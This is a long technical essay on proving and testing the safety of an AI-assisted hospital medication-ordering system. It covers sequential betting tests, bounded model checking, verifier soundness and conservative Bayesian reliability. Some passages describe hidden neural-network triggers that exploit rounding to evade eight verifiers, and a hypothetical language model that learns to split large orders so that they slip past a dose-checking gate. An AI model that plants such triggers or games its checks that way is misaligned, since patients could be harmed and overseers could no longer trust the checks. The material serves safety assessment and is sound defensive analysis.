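The zero-failure rule requires the hospital to fix the number of tests in advance. Suppose it starts with 299,572 tests for its limit of 1 in 100,000, and one fails. It then continues to about 474,000 tests, the target for one failure. If a second test fails, it continues to about 630,000.

A system exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing at each target on its own. But the hospital has given it three opportunities to pass, so its overall chance rises to 7.6 per cent by the second target and 9.4 per cent by the third. If the hospital kept extending the test in this way indefinitely, the system would eventually pass.

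Statisticians have known about the problem since at least the 1940s. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, trace it to William Feller's criticism of research on extrasensory perception. Francis Anscombe later called it "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Yet in an anonymous survey of over 2,000 psychologists, 56 per cent admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking whether their results were significant. Ramdas and colleagues would rather give researchers methods that remain valid under this practice than discourage it.

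### Betting against a failure rate

Those methods treat a test as a bet. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on each test that the system's failure rate is below the limit. The odds are fair if the failure rate is exactly at the limit and unfavourable if it is higher, so in either case no strategy can increase the gambler's expected money. Large winnings are therefore evidence that the failure rate is below the limit. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes an e-value as the winnings in such a game. An e-process tracks the winnings from test to test.

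Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, caps the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 units at 1 in 20 if the failure rate is at or above the limit. If that chance were higher, the gambler could plan to stop on reaching 20 and expect to leave with more than 1 unit, which is impossible in a game without an advantage. The hospital can therefore check the winnings after every test and stop as soon as they reach 20, with at most a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accepting the system.

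To test a limit of 0.001, the gambler needs a specific alternative to bet on, such as a failure rate of 0.0001. The best bet multiplies the money by the probability of each result under the alternative, divided by its probability at the limit:

pass: (1 − 0.0001)/(1 − 0.001) ≈ 1.0009

failure: 0.0001/0.001 = 0.1

Each pass adds about 0.09 per cent to the gambler's money, so 3,327 passes without a failure bring it to 20. A failure takes away nine-tenths of the money, and the gambler needs about 2,557 more passes to win it back. The table compares this bet with the fixed-sample rule and with a more cautious bet on a rate of 0.0005.

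| Failures | Tests needed, number fixed in advance | Betting on 0.0001 | Betting on 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 3,327 | 5,987 |
| 1 | 4,742 | 5,885 | 7,374 |
| 2 | 6,294 | 8,443 | 8,760 |
| 3 | 7,752 | 11,001 | 10,146 |

Being able to stop at any time requires 11 per cent more tests if there are no failures and 24 per cent more if there is one. After a failure, though, the hospital can carry on testing, whereas under the fixed-sample rule it would have had to choose the row before it started.

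The alternative affects how long the test takes, but not whether the result is valid. Betting on 0.0001 is faster if the system is very safe, but betting on 0.0005 loses less at each failure and has more money left by the third. The hospital can also split the starting money between the two bets and add up the winnings, as long as it chooses the split before seeing any results.

For the hospital's real limit of 1 in 100,000, with a bet on 1 in a million, the winnings would reach 20 after about 333,000 clean tests. The budget covers 100,000, which would bring the winnings to about 2.5. A system at the limit has at most a 41 per cent chance of ever reaching 2.5, so the hospital could claim to be below the limit with 59 per cent confidence. The fixed-sample rule gives 63 per cent for the same tests. Both are far too low, but the hospital could add more tests to the betting result next month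 and keep its guarantee.

A confidence sequence extends the idea from one limit to a range of possible rates. The tester bets separately against each possible failure rate and, after every test, keeps the rates against which the winnings are still below 20. With at least 95 per cent probability, the true rate stays in the range throughout testing. An ordinary 95 per cent interval carries that guarantee only at a single moment chosen in advance.

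Researchers now use these tools to evaluate language models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) uses betting as one way to build confidence sequences. *CELEUS* (2026) describes a procedure that tests selected questions from a pool and stops when the interval is narrow enough. The procedure splits the permitted error between two sources: the untested questions in the pool, and the difference between the pool and the wider population it came from. Developers who report a score on a fixed benchmark often leave out the second source.

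A tester who knows the largest number of tests they could ever run can use a threshold lower than 20. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (de la Peña, Klass and colleagues, 2026) calculates how far the actual risk of a false alarm falls below the limit set by Ville's inequality. In one of its examples, a tester has up to 150 trials to distinguish a success rate of 60 per cent from one of 50 per cent. A threshold of 13.15 keeps the risk of a false alarm below 5 per cent and raises the chance of detecting the higher rate from 64 to 71 per cent. But the guarantee covers only those 150 trials, and the risk may exceed 5 per cent if the tester continues.

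The same adjustment works for a limit of 0.001. If the hospital commits to at most 5,000 tests, it can lower the threshold to 14.83, which it reaches after 2,995 tests without a failure, 332 fewer than it would need without the cap. A run with even one failure would need more than 5,500 tests to reach the threshold, which exceeds the cap, so the procedure becomes the zero-failure rule.

Betting solves only the problem of when to stop. The tests must still come from the operational profile, and the judge must still recognise failures. Each bet must also be fair, given everything that came before it. Running the same prompt many times breaks this condition because early passes make further passes on that prompt more likely, so the gambler would collect money for nearly certain results.

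### Guarantees for a limited number of steps

Bounded model checking asks whether a system can fail within k steps of its start. An engineer describes the starting states with a formula I, the possible moves from one state to the next with T, and the bad states with B. A solver then looks for a sequence of states s₀ to sₖ that satisfies

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ))

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A solution is a run of the system that reaches a bad state, which the engineer can replay. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the system, as described, cannot fail within k steps. The engineer usually starts with a small k and increases it until time runs out. The guarantee for the last completed k remains valid, so the method is bounded in scope and can also stop at any time.

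A failure can occur just beyond the bound. Suppose the gate numbers its messages to the pharmacy from 0 to 255 and then starts again at 0, and the pharmacy's computer uses the numbers to recognise duplicates. After 256 messages, the computer could accept a delayed copy of an old order as a new one, and the patient would get the medicine twice. If the gate sends at most one message per step, a check of 200 steps misses this failure.

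The guarantee extends to all steps if the system can reach every reachable state within k steps. The smaller protocol between the gate and the pharmacy described earlier has 15,600 possible states. The shortest route to any reachable state visits no state twice, so 15,599 steps are always enough. The number needed is often far lower, but finding it can be as hard as the original problem.

Induction can use a small k to cover all steps. The engineer proves that the system is safe in its first k states, and that any k safe states in a row lead only to another safe state. The second proof has to cover every possible state, including ones that never occur in practice, so it may fail when k is small.

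Suppose the gate alternates between "idle" and "checking". Its program also contains an "override" state that leads to releasing an order unchecked, but no state leads to "override". With k = 1 the proof fails, because "override" is safe but the next state is bad. With k = 2 a counterexample needs two safe states in a row followed by a bad one. Nothing precedes "override", so no such sequence exists and the property holds forever. If "override" could also lead back to itself, no value of k would be enough, and the engineer would first have to prove that the gate never enters that state.

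When a neural network steers a physical system, the system's state consists of continuous quantities such as position and speed. *ReachLipBnB* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2022) calculates a box that is certain to contain every state the system could be in after one step, then uses that box to calculate the next. It checks that the boxes avoid the dangerous states at every step from 0 to T and that the last box lies inside a target region. It finds the edges of each box by branch and bound, which stops when the gap between an upper and a lower limit is small enough.

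Small overestimates at each step add up, so the boxes tend to grow and proofs over many steps become harder. But if the last box lies within the set of starting states, and the system's behaviour and the dangerous states do not change over time, the same proof applies again, so the guarantee for T steps extends to any number of steps.

When no such argument is available, the operator can limit how long the system runs. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the operator has verified it again. A shorter period leaves less to verify. They note that shutting down can be unsafe, for example when the system controls a moving car, so the system needs a reliable backup.

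The hospital could apply this to the connection between the gate and the pharmacy. If the two computers end each session after 20 steps, discard any undelivered messages, and start the next session from the same initial state, a proof for 20 steps covers every session.

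## What can still be wrong after a proof

Suppose a verifier proves that the hospital's small network flags every quantity above ten times the ward's monthly average. An unflagged overdose could still reach a patient. The ward's computer may do the arithmetic differently from the network the verifier analysed, or the verifier may have a bug. Even a correct proof about the right network does not help if the specification leaves out the harm or the ward differs from what the engineer assumed.

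### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps only a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format can represent 16,777,216 (2²⁴) exactly but not 16,777,217, so adding 1 to the first number leaves it unchanged. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the steps:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

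With 64-bit numbers, both orders of addition give 1. A GPU splits a long sum among many processors, and the order can change with the hardware, the software library or the number of inputs in a batch.

Many verifiers account for rounding errors by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up. The resulting range is certain to contain the exact answer, but the deployed network's actual output can fall outside it, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove in *No Soundness in the Real World*. In one of their examples, a neuron adds up 512 ones, then adds a number like 16,777,216 and subtracts it again. Every step is exact in that order, so a verifier that follows it returns a range containing only 512. If the deployed computer starts with the large number instead, each added 1 is lost to rounding and the answer is 0.

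The researchers planted neurons of this kind as hidden triggers in a network that reads handwritten digits. The network normally classified 98.11 per cent of test images correctly, but only 0.11 per cent when the trigger was active. On one GPU, a network with such a trigger had an accuracy of 0.11 per cent when it processed images one at a time and 98.11 per cent when it processed ten at once. The researchers then tried eight verifiers in ten configurations.

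| What activates the trigger | Did it activate in the deployment tests? | Verifier configurations that detected it |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit instead of 64-bit numbers, or the reverse | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy version | Yes | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder version | Yes | 4 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | No | 0 of 10 |

These failures required sabotage. In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually tiny and matter mainly when a verifier proves a claim by a narrow margin. For example, if it proves that a score is at least 0.3 and the claim only requires a score above zero, a rounding error of a millionth is harmless. But a wide margin doesn't protect against a supplier who plants a trigger, because the trigger can change the output by any amount.

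According to Szász and colleagues, the bounds do hold for the deployed network if it always adds numbers in the same order and the verifier copies its order, precision and rounding. The hospital can arrange this for a small network by running it on a single processor thread, but it is much harder for a large model spread over many GPUs. The researchers suspect that finding the order of addition with the most extreme result is NP-hard.

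Rounding also complicates judging in the verification competition. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits slightly, so two contradictory verdicts could both count as correct. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues ran every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If the software's output missed the required value by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still got its points, but the organisers did not count it against a tool that had reported a proof.

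### Bugs in the verifier

The upper line for a ReLU is u(z − l)/(u − l). Suppose a programmer types u(z + l)/(u − l) instead. For the network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, the two lines become (x − 1)/2 and (−x − 1)/2, which sum to −1. The verifier would "prove" that y never exceeds −1, although y is never negative. Running the network once would expose this mistake, but an error in a rule for a rarely used type of neuron could go unnoticed much longer.

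Researchers usually prove by hand that a new verifier's rules are sound, which takes expertise that few people have. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (Singh, Sarita and colleagues, 2025) describes ProveSound, a program that automatically checks rules written in a special-purpose language, for networks of any architecture. ProveSound would catch the sign error if the error were in those rules, but not if a programmer introduced it later while writing the verifier's code.

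The 2026 competition gives a rough idea of how often verifiers make errors. Ladner and colleagues count the results from each tool that were incorrect or lacked a counterexample. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one. NeuralSAT had 94, or about one for every 28 properties it decided, and Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955.

The count combines errors with very different consequences. A tool that reports a failure without giving a counterexample wastes an engineer's time, while a false proof may lead people to use a dangerous system. The count may also miss some false proofs, because the organisers generally don't know the right answers beforehand. When tools disagree, the one that reports a failure has to supply a counterexample, and if no tool finds one, a false proof gets full marks.

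The penalty of 150 points for a wrong verdict, against 10 for a correct one, sets a fairly low standard of reliability. If a verdict is right with probability p, returning it earns on average

10p − 150(1 − p)

points, which is positive only when p is above 93.75 per cent. A tool could therefore gain points from verdicts that are wrong one time in 20. A safety case with a limit of 1 in 100,000 needs a far more reliable verifier, and should not put the chance of a bug at zero.

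Programs that check mathematical proofs can have bugs too. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, discusses a flaw in the proof checker Lean that someone used to produce a bogus proof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Both human and AI reviewers could see that the proof relied on a trick. One party to a bet described in the post predicts that a false proof of this kind will get past both within a year.

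### Harms outside the specification

The dose limit in the gate's specification applies to single orders. If a nurse sends the same request by form and by email, the language model may draft two orders, each below the maximum. The patient could then receive twice the intended dose, even though the proof about the gate is still true.

Training can widen such a gap. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measure that tracks harm well in normal conditions may stop doing so once a system optimises for it, an effect called Goodhart's law. If the developer rewarded the language model for every order that passed the gate, the model might learn to split an order for 1,500 milligrams into two orders for 750 milligrams each.

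Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, describes how engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. The tool could rule out certain bugs, but it proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes roughly 20 per cent of the failure risk to software. On those figures, flawless software would still leave a failure rate of about 40 per cent.

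### Errors in the model of the environment

If nobody recorded a patient's penicillin allergy, the gate will release an order for penicillin, even though the proof is correct about the record. A network upgrade could also let the channel to the pharmacy hold more than the three messages the protocol proof assumes.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this risk. If the model of the environment is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proved for n steps holds in the real world with probability at least

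(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a 20-step session between the gate and the pharmacy, the formula gives 98 per cent when ε is 1 in 1,000. To keep the risk from model errors below 1 in 100,000 per session, ε can be at most about 1 in 2 million. Under the zero-failure rule, the hospital would have to observe about 6 million steps without an error to show this with 95 per cent confidence. The formula is cautious, since many model errors would do no harm.

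### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Researchers disagree about how much formal proof can offer AI safety, given how much it depends on specifications and models. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim, arguing in *Provably safe systems* that developers will soon be able to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) that provably meets human requirements, and that this is the only way to guarantee control of it.

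Both also co-wrote the more flexible proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues, known as guaranteed safe AI. Its model of the world can allow a set of possible behaviours instead of predicting what each person will do, and the proof must then hold for all of them. The specification can be conservative too, forbidding some safe actions to exclude every dangerous one. It can also be narrow. The paper's examples include a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens and a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

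A conservative model is more likely to be true, but it supports fewer useful claims. A proof of the hospital gate's rules assumes nothing about the language model, so it holds for any order the language model drafts. But an engineer who also allowed for any possible error in the allergy records could no longer prove that patients never receive a medicine they are allergic to.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. He also thinks even a small language model has far too many weights to verify, and doubts that verified software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. He still wants formal verification to be one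 part of a wider portfolio.

Dickson doubts that anyone can model the most serious threats. He argues that predicting precisely whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Collecting the starting data would be just as hard. A map of one-millionth of a human brain, finished in 2024, took up 1.4 petabytes.

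Nora Ammann, another author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, answers both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She points out that a model can correctly place a temperature below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value. To show that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins could get it through the outer membrane of a human cell. That means modelling pairs of proteins in a tiny patch of membrane instead of a whole body. The check would reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that it is beyond current capabilities.

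In reply, she narrows the claim so that it no longer requires simulating a body. Dickson had also mentioned that someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert a harmful sequence directly into a human cell's DNA. The membrane check would not address that harm, so the safety case would need another specification for it.

Dickson also says that advocates hope to prove failure rates of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach requires only a quantified limit on the risk, and the definition that Dalrymple and colleagues give allows this. They also point out that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs makes them explicit. This is a fair answer to anyone who would rely on tests alone, since testing also rests on the assumption that the tests resemble real use.

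They also argue, less convincingly, that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated and dangerous plans, the world must be predictable enough to model. Such a system can change its plan as events unfold, while a proof has to allow for every possibility in advance.

Advocates also plan for errors in the model. They would add a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. Ammann's example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which trained in a simulation that represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has proved a limit on the simulation's error, but a monitor could detect when the real ball behaves differently. The need for a monitor supports part of the sceptics' case, because if the guarantee covered the real world, the monitor would have nothing to detect.

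The two sides largely agree about where proofs are useful. Ammann does not think the approach suits chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for power grids, supply chains and critical software, and Dickson also expects verification to help prevent bugs in software that runs infrastructure. They disagree about systems that affect human bodies and minds. In the comments on Ammann's post, a reader asked how anyone could build a conservative model of human psychology. The post describes one way to avoid needing such a model, which is to accept an answer only with a proof that it is the only correct one. An AI system then could not use its choice of answer to pass on anything harmful. The reader asked how much valuable work could meet that condition.

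AI has made proofs easier to produce. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reports that the success rate of automatic verification rose from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. AI systems that had to write both code and a proof succeeded 82 per cent of the time in the programming language Dafny and 27 per cent in Lean. In a 2024 post also called *Provably Safe AI*, Goldhaber and Omohundro predicted that within two years AI might turn a specification into verified software in an afternoon, but noted that such tools still need an accurate specification. Dickson had accepted that AI would help with proofs and argued that modelling and specification were the harder part, so easier proofs do not settle the dispute. Ammann expects AI to help there as well, by drafting models and finding gaps in specifications for people to review.

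### Which assumptions are cheap to test

Hatfield-Dodds is right that a proof moves uncertainty into its assumptions. A proof is still worthwhile when those assumptions are easier to test than the original claim. The hospital would need about 3,000 GPU-hours to show a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 by testing the whole system, but it could test some of the assumptions behind its proofs with only minutes of computing.

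| Assumption | Inexpensive test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed network computes what the verifier analysed. | Run many inputs on the ward's computer in batches of different sizes, and compare the outputs with a high-precision calculation. | A trigger that needs a rare order of addition |
| The verifier has no bug. | Give it problems with known answers, and check that sampled outputs of the network fall within its bounds. | A bug that affects only some networks |
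| The specification includes the harm. | Compare it with reports of past incidents. | Harms that nobody has reported |
| The environment matches the model. | Log events, and raise an alarm when one breaks a stated assumption. | Assumptions that nobody wrote down |

In the experiments by Szász and colleagues, none of the eight test environments activated the hardest trigger, so comparing outputs would not have revealed it. Fixing the order of addition and having the verifier use the same order would solve this problem.

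The competition offers ready-made problems for testing a verifier. The right verdicts for its 3-SAT networks are known because the puzzles behind them have known answers. Ladner and colleagues also describe SoundnessBench, which includes false properties whose counterexamples are hard for standard searches to find. A verifier that "proves" one of those properties has a bug. The competition tool ACT already compares its bounds with sampled outputs as it runs. The hospital could also repeat the proof with a second verifier that shares no code with the first.

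Checking the specification takes a pharmacist's time but almost no computing. If an old report describes a patient who received two orders, each below the maximum dose, and the specification permits both, the hospital has found a gap before the new system harms any patient.

The gate can count the messages in its channel automatically, but staff have to ask patients to find allergies missing from the records. If they question 300 randomly chosen patients and every allergy is already on record, the hospital can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of patients have one missing. That limit is far above 1 in 100,000, so the safety case also needs evidence of how often the agent would order a medicine when the patient's allergy to it is unrecorded.

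## Dividing a budget between proof and testing

A developer with a fixed budget can spend all of it on tests or divide it between tests and a proof. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) asks which is better but leaves the question open. For the hospital's ordering system, the answer depends mainly on how much the proof would cost and how many requests it would cover.

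### The hospital's calculation

The hospital can divide its requests into classes and add up what each class contributes:

total failure rate = Σ (share of requests in the class) × (failure rate in the class)

Passed tests put an upper limit on the failure rate in a class, and a proof lowers that limit to zero if the proof applies to the real system.

A proof about the gate alone does not achieve this for any class, because the language model could still order the wrong medicine at a permitted dose. But suppose 90 per cent of requests arrive on a standard form. The hospital could have an ordinary program turn each form into an order, and try to prove that every such order matches the form and obeys the gate's rules. The language model would read only the emails and notes.

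Without a proof, the zero-failure rule requires 299,572 passed tests to show with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000. Those tests would take 2,996 GPU-hours, but the hospital has only 1,000. With the proof, only emails and notes can fail. They make up a tenth of requests, so their failure rate can be ten times as high, or 1 in 10,000, without exceeding the overall limit. Ruling out a higher rate takes 29,956 tests on emails and notes, or 300 GPU-hours. The proof is therefore worth doing if it takes at most the remaining 700 GPU-hours.

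| Share of requests covered by the proof | Failure rate to rule out for the rest | Tests needed | GPU-hours for tests | GPU-hours left for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 2,996 | Over budget |
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 | 149,786 | 1,498 | Over budget |
| 80% | 1 in 20,000 | 59,914 | 599 | 401 |
| 90% | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 300 | 700 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 | 970 |

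The hospital saves about 30 GPU-hours of testing for each percentage point of requests the proof covers. If the proof covers less than about two-thirds of requests, the hospital would exceed its budget even if the proof itself used none of it.

The proof attempt may also fail. If the hospital spends 700 hours and gets no proof, the remaining 300 hours of tests, spread over all requests, can support a limit of only 1 in 10,000. Spending all 1,000 hours on tests would have supported a limit of 3 in 100,000. Neither is low enough to meet the hospital's requirement, so on this budget the proof is its only chance of supporting the claim.

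### Adding doubt about the proof

The proof may not apply, for example because the specification leaves out a harm. Suppose the hospital puts the chance of this at 1 per cent. If it ran no tests on the forms, it would have to allow for every one of them leading to a harmful order. The forms would then add 0.9 × 0.01 to the total. This is 0.9 per cent, or 900 times the limit.

A small number of tests removes most of this risk. If 2,995 tests on forms all pass, the hospital can put the failure rate for forms below 1 in 1,000. These tests take 30 GPU-hours, which leaves 670 for the proof. The total is now

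forms: 0.9 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 9 in a million

emails and notes: 0.1 × 0.0001 = 10 in a million

The forms have nearly doubled the total, to 19 in a million, and the limit is 10 in a million.

This sum has two flaws. One is that it adds two confidence bounds that each have up to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong may be as high as 10 per cent. To keep the total to 5 per cent, the hospital can allow each bound a 2.5 per cent chance of error, but it then needs 23 per cent more tests for the same limits.

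The hospital can get a tighter bound without extra tests by treating all the tests as one experiment. If both failure rates were at their limits, the chance of passing every test would be 5 per cent of 5 per cent, or 0.25 per cent, so the hospital can rule out that combination with far more than 95 per cent confidence. A bound calculated from all the tests together allows either rate to be at its limit, but not both. This bound is 10 in a million at 95 per cent confidence.

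The sum also wrongly mixes confidence bounds with probabilities. The 1 per cent is a degree of belief about the proof, while the 1 in 1,000 is a bound from a method that is usually right. Multiplying them gives an average over two very different situations. The total is at most 10 in a million if the proof applies but could be 910 in a million if it doesn't, and more testing of emails and notes would barely change the higher figure.

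A confidence bound also says little about the probability that the next request fails. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, consider an expert who has a doubt x that the failure rate is below y, and is willing to say nothing else. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the rate is exactly y if the expert is right and 1 if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure is then

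x + y − xy

With 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, this comes to 5.1 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the rate is not below that limit, so a stricter limit at the same confidence would barely reduce it.

Bishop and colleagues had seen engineers reason that if they are 99 per cent confident a rate is below 1 in 100,000, they can be certain it is below 1 in 1,000. But the formula supports only about 1 in 100. To justify a lower rate, the expert has to say more about the remaining 1 per cent of doubt or collect evidence that reduces it.

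### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bayesian inference puts both kinds of uncertainty on the same scale. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it after each test. Choosing the prior is difficult because few experts have seen enough comparable systems to give a probability for every rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a few beliefs that the assessor can defend. It then finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the worst result.

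Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, need just one belief, the probability P that the software has no dangerous faults. They prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining probability on a single failure rate q. After n passed tests, the probability that the next request fails is

(1 − P) q (1 − q)ⁿ / (P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ)

For the hospital's forms, P is 0.99 and n is 2,995. If q were 1 in 100, the tests would almost certainly have exposed it, so it adds almost nothing. If q were 1 in 100,000, the tests could easily have missed it, but it would seldom cause harm. The worst value of q is between these, at about 1 in 3,000, and gives a probability of about 1.2 in a million.

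Forms then add 1.1 in a million to the hospital's total instead of 9 in a million. The earlier calculation used a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and still gave it the full 1 per cent probability. But a program with that failure rate would pass all the tests only 5 per cent of the time, so passing them should have made the hospital doubt the proof less.

Estimating the probability that a program has no faults is especially useful when the program will run for a long time. A program with a 90 per cent chance of being fault-free has at least a 90 per cent chance of never failing, however long it runs. Strigini and Povyakalo calculate that a failure rate alone would have to be at most 1 in 100,000 to give the same assurance for 10,000 requests.

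A prior that looks pessimistic can produce an optimistic result. Suppose an assessor assumes that the program, if faulty, is equally likely to have any failure rate between 0 and 1. Its average rate would then be 50 per cent, but a handful of passed tests would rule out most of those rates, and the assessor would soon become confident in the program. The worst-case calculation avoids this because its value of q depends on the number of tests.

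If even one test fails, the program has a fault. The hospital has made no claim about how often a faulty program might fail, so in the worst case it fails almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo regard the argument's fragility as an advantage. When a supposedly faultless safety product fails, engineers normally take it out of service and look for the fault, and the old argument no longer applies. After one harmful order from a form, the hospital would have no reason to treat 90 per cent of requests as covered.

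The figure for P needs its own evidence. An organisation might cite earlier products from the same process that ran for years without trouble, or the share of known faults that its verification catches. Neither is conclusive, because a past product may contain a fault that nobody has found. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest assuming that such products have a failure rate close to zero instead of exactly zero, which changes the result little if the rate is low enough. They acknowledge that few organisations have good data of this kind.

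The method doesn't work in this form for emails and notes. Bensalem and colleagues point out that failures in machine-learning models are too easy to find for anyone to believe such a model is perfect. If P is zero, the formula reduces to q, which can be as close to 1 as the assessor likes, and passed tests make no difference.

The assessor therefore needs some other belief to start from. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of being 90 per cent confident that the chance of a catastrophic failure from a particular unsafe state is below 0.001. A belief like this about the language model might rest on its record at other hospitals.

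Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much harder caution about the prior can make it to justify confidence in a system. In their example, the goal is 99 per cent confidence that a system will handle its next 46 requests correctly. One assessor uses a complete prior in which every failure rate is equally likely. A more cautious assessor uses only three probabilities from that prior: that the rate is below 1 in a million, that it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and that it is above 1 in 10,000.

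| Failures seen | Requests needed with the complete prior | Requests needed with the worst prior that fits the three facts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

When no test fails, the cautious assessor needs ten times as many tests. If the same factor applied to the hospital's emails and notes, testing them would take 3,000 GPU-hours instead of 300, and the hospital would again be far over budget. The hospital and its regulator should therefore agree on a prior before dividing the budget.

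The worst prior also depends on the claim. With the complete prior, 4,602 passes also support about 82 per cent confidence in the next 1,000 requests. The cautious assessor needs 51,882 passes for that claim, about 5,000 more than for the next 46 requests. Salako and Muhammad stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular question and set of observations, so an assessor can't use one cautious prior for everything.

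### A complex system with a "possibly perfect" backup

The gate can protect against some of the language model's mistakes on emails and notes, even though it covers those requests only partly. Multiplying two components' failure rates is usually the wrong way to estimate how often both fail, because the same request can be difficult for both. Suppose the language model and the small neural network each fail on 1 note in 1,000, and every failure occurs on the 1 per cent of notes that are hard to read. Each then fails on one in ten of those hard notes. Even if their mistakes on a hard note are independent, both fail on 1 note in 10,000, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would give 1 in a million.

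*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes a case in which multiplying is valid. The work grew out of the licensing of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two systems that can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was free of faults. The backup is much simpler and does not depend on software. Littlewood and Rushby call such a backup "possibly perfect", meaning that it may have no design fault that could cause a dangerous failure.

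Let p_A be the probability that the complex system A fails on a random request, and p_B the probability that the simple system B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, which is that it fails whenever A does. The whole system then fails only if A fails on this request and B is imperfect. Whether B is imperfect was settled when somebody built it and does not depend on which request arrives. For known values of p_A and p_B, this gives

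probability of system failure ≤ p_A × p_B

This result holds even for difficult requests because, if B is perfect, it handles every request correctly. Suppose the language model writes a dose above the permitted maximum on 1 email in 1,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the gate is imperfect. The chance that a given email leads to an order above the maximum is then at most 1 in 100,000.

In practice the assessor does not know p_A and p_B, and doubts about them may go together. If the language model keeps failing, the assessor may wonder whether the engineers who wrote the gate's rules misunderstood the ward as well. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a probability C that some shared cause defeats both systems:

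C + p_A × p_B

They consider 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for A and 1 in 100 for B plausible and cautious values for a well-designed system. The total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. They think an imperfection probability as low as 1 in 10,000 may be credible for B. That would lower the total to about 1 in 100,000, but no further work on the proof could bring the total below C. A hospital whose whole limit is 1 in 100,000 would do better to look for shared causes.

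An incident on an Airbus A340 shows how a shared cause can defeat a backup. In February 2005, two of the plane's engines stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one judged healthier sent the commands, but on this flight that computer could not send any. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system did not pass on its alarm unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to the same flawed idea of what made a computer healthy.

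An assessor may have confidence bounds instead of single probabilities for A and B. For this case, Littlewood and Rushby quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If the assessor is 95 per cent sure that p_A is below 1 in 10,000 and 90 per cent sure that p_B is too, the assessor can be 85 per cent sure that the system's failure rate is below 1 in 100 million. The rule holds even if the two doubts are related, so it is a safe way to divide an error allowance between a proof and a test.

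### When a second kind of evidence helps

A proof and a test can also support the same claim about the same component. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) suggests that such combinations may help with a problem it found in an argument about cyber misuse, where every claim had to be true for the conclusion to hold. Ten independent claims with 95 per cent confidence each would give only 60 per cent confidence in the conclusion. If several different arguments supported each claim, the conclusion could still hold when one of those arguments failed.

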